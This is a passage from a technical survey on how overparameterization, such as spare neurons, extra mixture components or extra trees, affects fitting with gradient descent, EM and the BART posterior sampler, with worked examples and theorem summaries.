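The amount of fresh text may explain much of the difference between these studies. Copies of a model that is too small for its data share errors that averaging cannot remove. When models train repeatedly on a small amount of text, more of their error comes from overfitting that differs between runs, and averaging reduces this error. Kim and colleagues also point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which each network learns only one of several useful features and an ensemble collects more of them. Random-feature models cannot show this effect because their features don't change during training.

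A single model can keep most of the ensemble's advantage with one-eighth of the parameters. Kim and colleagues used eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text, then trained a new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained only on the original text. A network with 300 million parameters can therefore represent a predictor almost as good as the ensemble, even though training on the original text alone did not produce one.

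## Do extra neurons or mixture components make fitting easier?

Training may never find a good fit that the model can represent, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments with language models. Researchers can study this gap more directly by generating data from a known model and counting how often a search recovers it. In these studies, overparameterization usually means fitting more components than the known model has. Most of them have no label noise or assume unlimited data, so they measure computational value and not benign overfitting.

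### Students with spare neurons

Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, generated labels with a random teacher network of 60 ReLU neurons and 150 inputs. They then trained students with 60, 120, 240 and 480 neurons by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few examples. The larger students converged much faster. They plotted convergence speed but did not report how often runs succeeded. Each update takes about eight times as much computation for the largest student as for the smallest, so the saving in computing time is smaller than the saving in steps.

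They also explain why extremely wide networks are easy to fit. If a network has at least as many hidden neurons as training examples, training only the output weights is usually enough to fit the data exactly. This is a linear problem, as in random-feature regression. In 2014 they expected such networks to "overfit in any reasonable scenario", but later work on benign overfitting has shown that this was too pessimistic for some kinds of data.

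Livni and colleagues give an algorithm for training networks whose neurons square their input. It adds one neuron at a time, much like boosting. They prove that about 2βk²/ε neurons are enough to come within ε of the training loss of the best network with k neurons of bounded size, where β measures how sharply the loss curves. With k = 10, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 neurons.

But extra neurons can't make every problem easy. Finding the best weights for a small network of fixed size is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it for all data sets. A larger student network avoids this obstacle, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, some small teacher networks produce labels that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict, whatever model it uses.

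Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured success rates. Their networks add up ReLU neurons with all output weights fixed at 1, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and gradient descent minimizes the exact expected error, as if there were unlimited data. For each combination of sizes up to 20 neurons, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a spurious local optimum:

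| Teacher neurons | No spare neurons | One spare | Two spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | Not tested |

With an 18-neuron teacher, an 18-neuron student needed ten runs on average to find the optimum. A student with one spare neuron needed 1.6, and with two spare neurons every run succeeded. Each training step with two spare neurons takes only about 11% more computation, so the spare neurons have computational value here.

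Safran and Shamir used exact arithmetic to prove that the stuck runs had stopped next to true local optima and were not just progressing slowly. In their smallest example, which has six student and six teacher neurons, five student neurons nearly match five teacher neurons, but each is tilted slightly towards the sixth. The remaining student neuron points away from the sixth teacher neuron, and turning it around would first raise the error. A student with one spare neuron can get stuck in a similar way, with both leftover neurons pointing away from the unmatched teacher neuron.

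These local optima still fit fairly well. In the six-neuron example, the student's mean squared error is about 0.05 and the teacher's output has a variance of 2.05, so the student explains about 98% of the variance. It is unclear whether two spare neurons are enough for larger teachers. With one spare neuron, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 49.1% as the teacher grows from 8 to 19 neurons, and Safran and Shamir only conjecture that enough spare neurons would remove all bad local optima.

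### Why great width keeps the problem almost linear

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent fits any training labels if the network has far more neurons than there are training examples. Their network has m hidden ReLU neurons, and its output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x).

The output weights aᵣ are random signs, and training changes only the hidden weights wᵣ. The n training inputs all have length 1.

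Let u be the list of the network's predictions at the training inputs and y the list of labels. With very small steps, the predictions change at the rate

du/dt = H(y − u).

The entry of the matrix H for examples i and j is the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ times the share of neurons that are active on both examples. A neuron is active on an example when its weighted sum of the example's inputs is positive. If H were constant, this would be a linear problem like the earlier regression, and the gap between u and y would shrink exponentially, with the slowest part shrinking at a rate equal to the smallest eigenvalue of H.

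Let λ₀ be this eigenvalue for an infinitely wide network at the start of training. With only two inputs, λ₀ is ⅓ if they are 60° apart and about 0.035 if they are 10° apart, so fitting different labels takes about ten times as long at 10°. If the inputs are identical, λ₀ is zero and no function can fit different labels. Du and colleagues show that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

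In a network of finite width, H changes during training because neurons switch on and off. But in a wide network each neuron moves only a little, because the change in the network's output is spread across all m neurons. For labels of size about 1, a neuron's total movement is at most of order n/(λ₀√m). A neuron can switch on or off for an example only if its starting weighted sum was closer to zero than that, so very few do.

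The proof allows each neuron to move by an amount of order λ₀/n². Combining the two expressions gives a required width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴. The full theorem requires a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared training error after time t is then at most exp(−λ₀t) times its starting value.

For 100 examples, n⁶ is a trillion neurons. In practice, far fewer can be enough. Zhang and colleagues' network with 512 hidden neurons fitted almost all of its random labels. Du and colleagues used the simplest available probability bounds and expected that other bounds could reduce the required width. Their guaranteed rate depends on λ₀ and not on the width m, so the theorem does not imply that widening an already wide network speeds up training.

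The theorem holds for random labels as well as real ones, so it cannot explain why predictions are good. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin conjecture that easy training and good predictions are linked, because gradient methods implicitly favour certain exact fits and overparameterization makes the fitted noise harmless.

The nearly linear regime shows how such a connection could work. Gradient descent in this regime ends close to the exact fit that changes the starting weights the least, the analogue of the minimum-norm interpolator. Whether that fit predicts well depends on the data, as in linear regression. Haas and colleagues showed that infinitely wide ReLU networks in this regime do not overfit benignly when the number of inputs is fixed, so the width that makes training easy is not enough to make overfitting benign. The conjecture can therefore hold only for suitable data or training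 methods.

### How EM gets stuck

The standard way to fit a mixture model is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. Suppose that every bell curve has variance 1 and equal weight, so that only the centres are unknown. EM repeats two steps:

- For each data point, it calculates each curve's share, which is the curve's density at that point divided by the sum of all the curves' densities there.
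- It moves each centre to the average of the data, weighted by that curve's shares.

For example, if the current centres are 0 and 4, a point at 1 has shares of 0.98 and 0.02. The iterations never lower the likelihood, which is the probability density of the data under the model, but they can stop at a spurious local optimum. A common variant, gradient EM, moves the centres only a small distance per iteration and is equivalent to gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. Both methods search for one best setting of the parameters, whereas an MCMC sampler for the same mixture has to visit all the plausible settings.

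Researchers had conjectured that bad local optima disappear when the data are unlimited and come from equally weighted Gaussian curves of this kind. Jin, Zhang and colleagues disproved this for mixtures of three or more curves in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016). They placed two true centres much closer to each other than to the third, for instance at −5, 5 and 1,000. One local optimum then has one fitted curve at about 0 and two at about 1,000. Its average log-likelihood per data point is about 8.1 lower than that of the true centres, and moving −5 and 5 farther apart can make this gap arbitrarily large.

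EM cannot repair this fit because it assigns a curve at 1,000 almost no share of the points near −5 and 5, so the curve doesn't move towards them.

Random starts, which commonly place each centre on a randomly chosen data point, often lead to poor local optima. Jin and colleagues construct mixtures in which the centres form two distant groups, each of which splits into two smaller groups, and so on. If both groups have at least one fitted curve at the start, no curve crosses from one to the other, so the start has to divide the curves correctly at nearly every level. By the recursion in their proof, the chance of success is at most about 8% with eight curves, 0.12% with 16, and one in five million with 32. With M curves, the probability of failure is at least 1 − e^(−cM) for some positive constant c, so the analyst may need exponentially many restarts.

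Gradient EM fails in the same way. Jin and colleagues also prove that it almost never converges to a saddle point from which some small change would improve the fit, so true local optima are the likely cause of the failures.

### Freeing a weight that is already known

An unnecessary parameter can help a fitting algorithm escape a bad solution, even without an extra component. *Benefits of over-parameterization with EM* (Xu, Hsu and Maleki, 2018) studies a mixture of two Gaussian curves with variance 1, centred at θ* and −θ*. The analyst knows the weights and estimates only θ, the centre of the heavier curve.

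When θ* = 1 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, EM started with θ below about −0.25 ends at θ ≈ −0.89, with the heavier curve on the wrong side. That curve's large weight gives it too large a share of the data on the right, which pulls its centre to the right, but not far enough to cross zero. Xu and colleagues find numerically that this wrong solution exists only when the larger weight is below about 0.77. Above that, the pull is strong enough to move the centre to the correct side.

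EM can escape the stuck point if it also estimates the weight, even though the analyst already knows it. At that point, the shares of the data assigned to the curve with weight 0.7 add up to only about 50%, so the next iteration lowers its weight to about 0.5. Its centre then continues towards −1 and its weight towards 0.3, which gives the true mixture with the two curves' labels swapped.

Xu and colleagues prove that this works in general for two such curves with unlimited data. If EM starts with equal weights, it recovers the true mixture from almost every starting value of θ. When the true weights are unequal, the likelihood with a free weight has no spurious local optima.

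They also ran simulations with centres that need not be symmetric. The table shows how often EM succeeded from random starts, with the two curves 2 apart in the first three rows:

| Data | Weights known and fixed | Weights estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 curves, larger weight 0.7, unlimited data | 51% | 100% |
| 2 curves, larger weight 0.7, 1,000 points | 50% | 80% |
| 2 curves, larger weight 0.52, 1,000 points | 80% | 50% |
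| 3 or 4 curves, 2,000 points, four cases | 14.5–16.7% | 86–100% |

The third row is an exception. When the weights are almost equal, assigning them to the wrong curves causes less error than the limited sample does, so freeing them helps little.

Xu and colleagues also ran EM with fixed weights once for every way of matching the starting centres to the weights, and kept the best result. This generally succeeded at least as often as estimating the weights, but it takes 24 runs for four curves. Estimating the weights therefore seems to help mainly because the order of the starting centres no longer matters, so EM doesn't have to be run for every order.

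### Enough components to cover every group

Letting the mixture weights vary during fitting does not solve the problem Jin and colleagues described, in which some groups of true components start with too few fitted ones. The natural remedy is to fit more components than the true mixture has. *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a modest surplus is enough for gradient EM to converge globally if the true components are far apart.

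Let there be m true curves in d dimensions, and let π be the smallest of their weights. The analyst fits n curves that start at randomly drawn data points with equal weights. The theorem requires n to be at least a constant times

(1/π) ln(2m/(δπ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss then falls below any chosen target in a polynomial number of steps. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the model's log-likelihood per data point falls short of the true distribution's. If the true weights are all comparable, π is about 1/m, so the required number of fitted curves is of order m ln m.

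The logarithm comes from the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set. With ten equally common and well-separated true curves, ten random starting points cover all of them 0.04% of the time. The chance rises to 21% with 20 starting points, 95% with 50 and 99.4% with 70.

The theorem also requires the smallest distance Δ between two true centres to satisfy

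Δ ≥ C max{√ln(dnmΔ_max/π), √(dn)},

where Δ_max is the largest such distance and C is a large constant. With 50 fitted curves in ten dimensions, √(dn) is about 22, while a typical data point is only about 3 from its own centre. This is a strong condition, and it becomes stricter as the analyst adds curves. Recovering the centres from a polynomial number of samples requires a separation of only about √ln m, so there may be room to weaken it. But separation alone does not remove the bad local optima, since Jin and colleagues' negative result also covers mixtures that are this well separated. The August 2026 revision of the paper dropped two further assumptions from the 2025 version.

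The algorithm is a slight variant of ordinary gradient EM. Each iteration first finds nearly optimal weights for the current centres, then moves the centres by one gradient step. The weight problem is convex, so it has no spurious local optima. The weights must be updated because the analyst cannot know in advance how many fitted curves will share each true one. For example, if three fitted curves start near a true curve with a weight of 0.2, their weights must add up to 0.2. The procedure is the limit of gradient EM when the weights change much faster than the centres.

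The proof has two stages. At the start of the first, every true centre has at least one fitted curve nearby. Moving each fitted centre towards its nearest true centre lowers the loss, and the gradient points sufficiently in that direction. Interactions between groups of curves around different true centres are exponentially small, so the proof can treat each group almost separately. The loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps, until it reaches a small threshold.

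Below the threshold, even exponentially small interactions matter, because they could be larger than the remaining loss. Zhou and colleagues therefore prove that when the loss is small, each group of fitted curves has nearly the right total weight, nearly the right average centre and little spread. This lets them bound the interactions in terms of the loss, which then falls to zero at a rate of 1/T², where T is the number of steps. Each fitted curve eventually either converges to a true centre or loses all its weight.

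In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, gradient EM with 10 or 15 fitted curves recovered a mixture of five, while a fit with exactly five got stuck with one curve between two true ones. The weights were free to vary in both cases, so the extra curves explain the different outcomes. They also ran 35 random starts for each of many combinations of m and n. Success became more frequent as n grew, with the transition from failure to success roughly following n = m ln m.

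### How spare components slow the final approach

The same spare components make the last part of the search slower. Suppose the true distribution is a single bell curve centred at 0, and the model is an equal mixture of two curves. If both fitted centres are at s, the loss is s²/2, or 0.005 for s = 0.1. If they are at s and −s, their errors largely cancel and the loss is about s⁴/4, or 0.000025 for the same s. The loss near the solution is therefore almost flat in the direction that moves the two centres apart.

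Gradient descent is slow in such a direction because its steps shrink with the slope. The loss y⁴ has slope 4y³, so gradient descent with very small steps follows dy/dt = −4y³. For large t, y² ≈ 1/(8t) and the loss falls like 1/t², the same rate as in the second stage of Zhou and colleagues' proof. With the correct number of well-separated curves and a good start, the loss falls exponentially instead.

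Xu and Du (2023) proved that surplus neurons also slow gradient descent, even when the teacher is a single neuron. The loss after T steps then falls only like 1/T³ instead of exponentially, as Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel (2026) recount in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*.

A small calculation suggests why. With Gaussian inputs and a teacher of length 1, one student neuron at a small angle θ (in radians) from the teacher has a loss of about θ²/4. Two student neurons of half the length, one on each side of the teacher at the same angle, have a combined loss of about θ³/(6π). For θ = 0.1, the losses are about 0.0025 and 0.00005. When the loss grows like θ³, gradient descent reduces it in proportion to 1/T³ over T steps.

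This is consistent with the exponential rate that Du and colleagues proved for very wide networks. Their loss covers a fixed number of training examples, and their network has enough neurons that each can stay near its starting point. In the single-neuron problem, the loss covers all possible inputs, so every student neuron that still contributes has to align with the teacher.

### Long steps along the flat direction

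Wang and colleagues show that a different choice of step size removes most of the slowdown for mixtures. They illustrate the idea with the loss

f(x, y) = x² + y⁴.

Here x stands for the error in the average position of a group of redundant curves, and y for their spread around that average. Starting at x = y = 1, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 shrinks x by 20% per step, so x falls below 0.01 after 21 steps. But y takes about 12,500 steps to fall below 0.01.

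The Polyak step size is the remaining loss divided by the squared length of the gradient. If x = 0, this is

y⁴/(4y³)² = 1/(16y²),

which grows as y shrinks. The new value of y is then y − 4y³/(16y²) = 3y/4. Each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance, and y falls below 0.01 after 17 steps.

Such long steps would fail on their own because x is never exactly zero. At y = 0.01 the step size is 625, which would multiply a small remaining x by about −1,249. About 32 ordinary steps would undo this growth. GDPolyak, a method from Davis and co-workers, therefore alternates one long Polyak step with several ordinary gradient steps.

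Wang and colleagues prove that the loss of an overparameterized mixture has the same shape near a solution, as long as each group of fitted curves has the correct total weight. The loss grows quadratically as a group's average centre moves away from the true one, but only with the fourth power of the curves' spread around a fixed average. GDPolyak therefore converges at a nearly linear rate. At a linear rate, each additional correct digit takes the same number of steps. In the guarantee for GDPolyak, the total number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. For ordinary gradient EM, each additional digit in the loss multiplies the total by about three.

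In a test of the method, 20 components were fitted to a mixture of three in five dimensions, using ten million data points and one Polyak step for every 20 gradient steps. Ordinary gradient EM soon corrected the average centre of each group but was very slow to reduce the spread within it. The Polyak steps reduced the spread sharply but slightly disturbed the averages, which the following gradient steps corrected.

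The method's second phase keeps the weights fixed, so if a group's total weight is wrong by a fraction Δ, the loss can level off at a value of order Δ². The Polyak step size also requires knowing the lowest possible loss. In these experiments that was zero, because the true mixture was known and the loss measured the distance from it. With real data, the analyst knows only the likelihood, not its maximum. Wang and colleagues leave the extension to finite samples for future work.

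One could also remove the spare curves after finding every group. Jin and colleagues cite a version of EM by Dasgupta and Schulman that starts with too many centres and later prunes the extras. Gradient EM prunes some curves itself by driving their weights to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this pruning is usually incomplete. After 50 iterations with 20 fitted curves and three true ones, more than three curves typically still had weights above 1%, especially in low dimensions.

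## Why might extra trees make a Bayesian tree ensemble easier to sample?

Unlike gradient EM, a Bayesian sampler has to keep moving after it finds good parameter values, so there are two ways to measure its speed. The hitting time of a region of parameter space is the number of steps the sampler takes to first reach it. The mixing time is the number of steps the sampler needs, from any starting point, before the distribution of its position is close to the posterior.

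For BART, there are theorems about both. Overparameterization here means having more trees than the true function has additive parts.

### The model and its sampler

BART models the label as a sum of m small trees plus normal noise with variance σ². Under the prior, a node at depth d splits with probability 0.95/(1 + d)², and its splitting variable and threshold are drawn uniformly from those available. Trees with one, two, three, four, and five or more leaves have prior probabilities of 5%, 55%, 28%, 9% and 3%. The leaf values are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s = 0.25/√m on the rescaled labels. The default noise prior gives σ a 90% chance of being below a rough estimate from the data, such as the residual standard deviation of a linear regression.

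The sampler starts with m trees that each have a single leaf, and updates them in turn. To update tree j, it first subtracts the predictions of all the other trees from the labels. If a flat has a rescaled price of 0.30 and the other 199 trees add up to 0.27, the residual is 0.03. The residuals then serve as the labels for a single-tree model, and the sampler proposes one of four moves:

| Move | Probability | Effect |
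|---|---|---|
| Grow | 25% | Splits a random leaf |
| Prune | 25% | Merges two leaves that share a parent |
| Change | 40% | Gives a random interior node a new splitting rule |
| Swap | 10% | Exchanges the rules of a parent and child that both split |

The sampler accepts a move from tree structure T to T* with probability

min{1, [p(T* | R) Q(T* → T)] / [p(T | R) Q(T → T*)]},

where R is the list of residuals and Q(T → T*) is the probability of proposing T* from T. The posterior probability p(T | R) is proportional to the prior probability of T times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the residuals averaged over the prior for the leaf values.

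Suppose the sampler proposes to split an empty tree (one with a single leaf). The number of available splitting rules cancels out of the acceptance ratio because the prior and the proposal both choose among them at random. If grow and prune moves are equally likely, the acceptance ratio is the likelihood ratio times 0.55/0.05 = 11. The sampler then always accepts the split if it makes the residuals at least an eleventh as likely as before, and accepts it 22% of the time if it makes them 2% as likely.

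Next, the sampler draws a new value for each leaf. For a leaf with k examples, the average draw is the mean residual multiplied by k/(k + σ²/s²). If σ = 0.1, σ²/s² is 0.16 with one tree and 32 with 200 trees. A leaf with 32 examples would therefore fit, on average, 99.5% of their mean residual in a single-tree model, but half of it in a 200-tree model, leaving the rest for the other trees to fit. After updating every tree, the sampler draws a new σ and begins another pass.

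In the 2010 journal version of their paper, Chipman and colleagues reported that the BART sampler "mixes dramatically better" than the corresponding single-tree sampler. The single-tree sampler tended to move quickly to one large tree and get stuck near it, while restarts of BART gave very similar results even on difficult problems. They argued that the BART sampler can gradually transfer part of the fit from one tree to another because many different sets of trees add up to the same function. They offered this argument to explain results on fairly small data sets and did not prove it as a theorem. Later simulations on larger data sets showed that BART can also mix slowly.

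### Why a single tree gets stuck

Ronen, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixing Time Lower Bound for a Simplified Version of BART*, proved the first lower bound for a sampler of this kind. Their model has one tree, discrete features and only grow and prune moves. With high probability over the training data, the mixing time is at least

exp(nV/(2σ²) − O(√(n log n))),

where V is the variance of the true function and σ² is the noise variance in the model. If V = σ², going from 100 to 200 examples multiplies the leading part of this bound by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

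Sampling is hard because a tree's root split is difficult to change. Two trees with different root splits can both represent the true function exactly, so both can have high posterior probability. But grow and prune moves can replace a root split only by first removing everything below it, so the sampler must pass through the empty tree. The empty tree explains none of the variation in the labels, and it becomes less probable as the amount of data grows.

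Tan and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, describe two limitations of its result. Reviewers had objected that a sampler that never moves between two trees may still make the right predictions if both trees represent the same function. They add that mixing time is measured from the worst possible starting point, whereas these samplers always start from the empty tree. Tan and colleagues therefore study the hitting time, which is how long the sampler takes to first reach the best trees from the empty tree, and prove that it can also grow exponentially.

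Their theorem covers the following example. Suppose a large flat is worth one unit more than a small one, and a lift adds another unit, but only to large flats. The simplest correct tree splits by size and then splits the large flats by lift, which takes three leaves. If the sampler splits by lift first, it has to split both sides by size, which takes four leaves. To get from the second tree to the first, the sampler must remove both size splits and then the lift split. If the four kinds of flat are equally common and σ² = 1, the true function has a variance of 0.69, so the bound grows like e^(0.34n), and another 100 examples multiply it by almost 10¹⁵.

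The theorem excludes change and swap moves, but a single swap would get the sampler unstuck in this example. Both children of the root have the same rule, so the swap exchanges that rule with the root's, and one prune then gives the three-leaf tree. But when Ronen and colleagues allowed all four moves for single trees on real data sets, the root split still changed in fewer than 0.2% of iterations.

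Kim and Ročková (2025), in *On mixing rates for Bayesian CART*, describe a different obstacle, which can occur with only one input. They run a single-tree sampler on a function that is zero except near the left edge, where it is positive on a narrow interval and equally negative on the next. The two parts cancel in any wider interval, so the tree must make several useless splits before it reaches one that improves the fit.

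Their hardest simulation has 512 examples and a noise variance of 1, and the function equals 8 on the first 1/32 of the range and −8 on the next 1/32. The signal is obvious on a plot, but the first four splits needed to reach it do not improve the fit. Under their prior, each one lowers the posterior probability by a factor of about 250, apart from chance variation. None of their 50 runs found the signal within a million iterations.

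They prove that the mixing time can grow exponentially with the depth of such a signal. If that depth grows like log n, the mixing time grows faster than any power of n, though not exponentially in n. They also prove that the mixing time grows only polynomially when the useful splits are connected, so that each one leads directly to the next. Both results assume that the prior probability of a split is n^(−c) with c above 2.5, which penalizes splits far more heavily than BART's default prior.

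### What the BART posterior favours

To study sums of trees, Tan and colleagues change the sampler slightly. They fix σ², choose a random tree to update at each step instead of taking the trees in turn, and calculate the acceptance probability after averaging over the leaf values of all the trees, not just the one being updated. The sampler's state is then a list of m tree structures. They also assume the features are discrete, so the number of possible states is finite and does not depend on n.

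Given the tree structures, the model is a linear regression with one 0-or-1 feature per leaf. Tan and colleagues measure the quality of an ensemble by its Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = (residual sum of squares)/σ² + df · log n + constant,

where df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of leaf features that are linearly independent. Lower values are better. Two trees that both split on whether a flat has a lift have four leaves but only two degrees of freedom, because the second tree adds no new functions. Spare trees therefore do not raise the BIC unless they make the model more flexible.

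For large n, the log of an ensemble's posterior probability is −BIC/2, up to a constant and an error that stays bounded as n grows. This has very different consequences for the two ways an ensemble can be wrong:

- If it can't represent the true function, its BIC is too high by about n times the squared bias divided by σ². With a squared bias of 0.01σ² and 10,000 examples the excess is 100, which divides the posterior probability by e⁵⁰.
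- If it can represent the true function but has one surplus degree of freedom, its BIC is too high by log n. This divides the posterior probability by √n, or 100 for the same sample.

As n grows, nearly all the posterior probability goes to the simplest ensembles that represent the truth exactly, and all other ensembles together get at most order 1/√n. No model can interpolate the noisy labels in this setting, because many examples have identical features but different labels.

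Extra trees do not change this target much. If the true function is a sum of m′ functions of one feature each, the minimum number of degrees of freedom is the same for every model with at least m′ trees and higher for models with fewer.

### A trap for two trees

Tan and colleagues assume that the true function is additive in at least two independent features. They prove that if the model has no more trees than this function has additive parts, the sampler's expected time to first reach the best ensembles grows at least as fast as √n.

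A small example shows how this happens. Let the price of a flat be the sum of an effect for its size class, from 1 to 4, and an effect for having a lift. The best two-tree ensemble has one tree that splits only by size and another that splits only by lift. It has 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom. But suppose both trees have first separated classes 1 and 2 from classes 3 and 4, and then divided the work like this:

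| | Next split in classes 1 and 2 | Next split in classes 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | Lift | Size |
| Tree 2 | Size | Lift |

This ensemble also represents the true function exactly. It has six degrees of freedom because it allows the lift's effect to differ between small and large flats. Its BIC is therefore log n above the minimum.

No single move improves this pair of trees. Each of the four possible prunes introduces bias by removing a size or lift effect that no other split supplies. Each of the eight possible grows adds a degree of freedom by letting the lift effect vary with size in an additional way. Every permitted change or swap also introduces bias. But the sampler can easily reach this state, because starting from two empty trees it can make every split on the way without raising the BIC by more than a bounded amount.

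To leave, the sampler has to accept a move that raises the BIC by at least log n. Such a move multiplies the posterior probability by at most about

exp(−½ log n) = 1/√n,

so the sampler accepts it with a probability of that order and needs about √n steps or more to get out. Tan and colleagues prove a general version. If the sampler has a fixed chance of reaching a bad ensemble before a good one, and every path between them crosses a barrier of height B in BIC, the expected hitting time is at least a constant times exp(B/2). With a barrier of log n, this gives:

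| Examples | Barrier, log n | √n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

The table shows that a hundred times as much data makes the bound ten times as large. Its entries are not predictions of the number of steps, because the theorem leaves the constant in front of √n unspecified and applies only once n is large enough. Analysts usually keep the number of iterations at a software default, regardless of the size of the data set.

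The growth can be faster if there are fewer trees than additive parts. For a sampler that uses only grow and prune moves, and parts that differ in complexity, Tan and colleagues prove a bound of order n^(q/2 − 1), where q is the number of constant pieces in the simplest part. If the simplest part has six pieces, the bound grows like n².

Getting stuck in the trap above would barely harm predictions. If an ensemble is unbiased and its leaf values are fit by least squares, the average variance of its predictions is about σ² times its degrees of freedom divided by n. With 10,000 examples, that is 0.0006σ² in the trap and 0.0005σ² at the optimum. The failure is almost purely computational, although a sampler that misses the most probable ensembles can also give misleading uncertainty intervals.

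### How spare trees open a way out

Now add two empty trees to the trapped pair. The sampler can first build the correct ensemble in the spare trees and then take down the old one:

| Stage | Trees 1 and 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped | Both mixed | Empty | Empty | 6 |
| Spare trees grown | Both mixed | Size | Lift | 6 |
| Tree 1 pruned | Tree 2 mixed | Size | Lift | 6 |
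| Tree 2 pruned | Both empty | Size | Lift | 5 |

The sampler grows tree 3 with three splits and tree 4 with one. These splits add no degrees of freedom, because the trapped trees can already represent any effect of size and any effect of a lift. Once the new trees are complete, the splits in the old ones are no longer needed, and the sampler can prune them one at a time without introducing bias. Pruning leaves the degrees of freedom unchanged, except that removing the last lift split lowers them. The sampler gets from the trap to an optimal ensemble in ten moves, and any increases in the BIC along the way stay bounded as n grows.

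With only two trees, the sampler would have to worsen the existing fit before it could build a better one. Tan and colleagues compare extra trees to the spare peg in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which makes it possible to rearrange a stack of discs.

They prove that if the true function is additive and the number of trees is at least twice the number of possible structures for a single tree, the mixing time has an upper bound that does not grow with n. The proof chooses a path between every pair of ensembles and shows that no step becomes a bottleneck, even when many of these paths use it. For technical reasons, the proof applies to a sampler that stays where it is half of the time.

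A counting argument suggests where the factor of two comes from. If a single tree has N possible structures and the ensemble has 2N trees, at most N of the trees can have different structures. The other N or more are duplicates, which the sampler can empty without losing any function the ensemble can represent. That leaves enough empty trees to hold one copy of every structure in any other ensemble.

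### How many trees does the theorem require?

The condition is very strong. With d binary features, a tree either has no split or splits on one of the d features and then has some tree on the remaining d − 1 features on each side. The number of structures is therefore

N_d = 1 + d · N²_{d−1}, with N₀ = 1.

Tan and colleagues do not give these numbers, but they follow directly from the theorem's condition:

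| Binary features | Structures for one tree | Trees required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 244 | 488 |
| 4 | 238,145 | 476,290 |

BART's default of 200 trees is enough for two binary features but not for three. With five, the requirement is about 567 billion.

In the example with four size classes and a lift, a tree has 555 possible structures, so the theorem requires 1,110 trees, but two spare trees were enough to escape the trap. This suggests that the theorem's condition could be much weaker, although it doesn't prove that four trees always mix quickly there, because other traps may require more spare trees. No one has shown that the condition is necessary, and Tan and colleagues write that they did not try to find the smallest number of trees that works. Their theorems do not determine how the mixing time depends on n when the number of trees is between m′ and twice the number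 of structures.

A bound that doesn't grow with n can also be enormous. The sampler in the theorem updates one random tree per step, so with 476,290 trees it would need more than six million steps on average just to select every tree at least once. By comparison, √n is 1,000 for a million examples. The theorems compare how the times grow, so they don't show that the larger ensemble is faster on any particular data set.

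### An interaction that spare trees do not solve

This escape depends on the true function being additive. Suppose instead that a flat's price is higher if it has both a lift and a balcony or neither, and lower by the same amount if it has exactly one. If all four combinations are equally common, flats with and without a lift have the same average price, as do flats with and without a balcony. A first split on either feature therefore does not improve the fit, and the difference appears only after a second split on the other feature.

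Tan and colleagues call this a pure interaction. They prove that, without change moves, the expected time to reach any ensemble that can represent the truth is at least of order √n, regardless of the number of trees. In every tree, the first useful split adds a degree of freedom without yet removing any bias. Empty trees give the sampler more places to try that split, but they don't make it more likely to accept the split.

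Prediction also suffers more here than in the additive trap. An ensemble that does not yet include the interaction is biased, and adding data does not remove that bias unless the number of steps also grows.

The narrow signal in Kim and Ročková's simulation is hard to find for the same reason as the pure interaction, but finding it takes several useless splits in a row instead of one. If each useless split raises the BIC by log n, then k of them form a barrier of k log n, which corresponds to a time of order n^(k/2).

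### Longer moves and higher temperatures

A sampler could also get past a barrier by proposing several changes at once and deciding only at the end whether to accept them, so it never has to accept the bad intermediate states. Tan and colleagues prove that when the true function is additive, the mixing time again has a bound that does not grow with n, for any number of trees, if each proposal combines enough random moves to get from any ensemble to any other.

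That can be very many moves. With two binary features and only grow and prune moves, two trees can be six moves apart, so two ensembles of 200 trees can be 1,200 moves apart. Most random sequences of that length would produce useless proposals. Computing the exact acceptance probability also requires summing over every sequence that could have produced the same proposal, which makes the method impractical in this form.

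Kim and Ročková propose a more targeted version for a single tree. Their "twiggy" sampler can add or remove a whole chain of splits in one move, so it can reach an isolated signal without having to accept each useless split separately. They prove that, in their one-input setting, its mixing time grows only polynomially with n, even for signals on which the standard sampler fails. A further variant uses the posterior probabilities of nearby trees to choose its proposals, and has an even smaller upper bound on mixing time.

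Tempering instead lowers the barriers by raising the marginal likelihood in the acceptance formula to the power 1/T, where T ≥ 1 is the temperature. A barrier of log n then has an effective height of (log n)/T, and the time to cross it changes from about √n to about n^(1/(2T)). For a million examples, ignoring the unknown constants, the crossing time falls from 1,000 to 32 at T = 2 and to 10 at T = 3.

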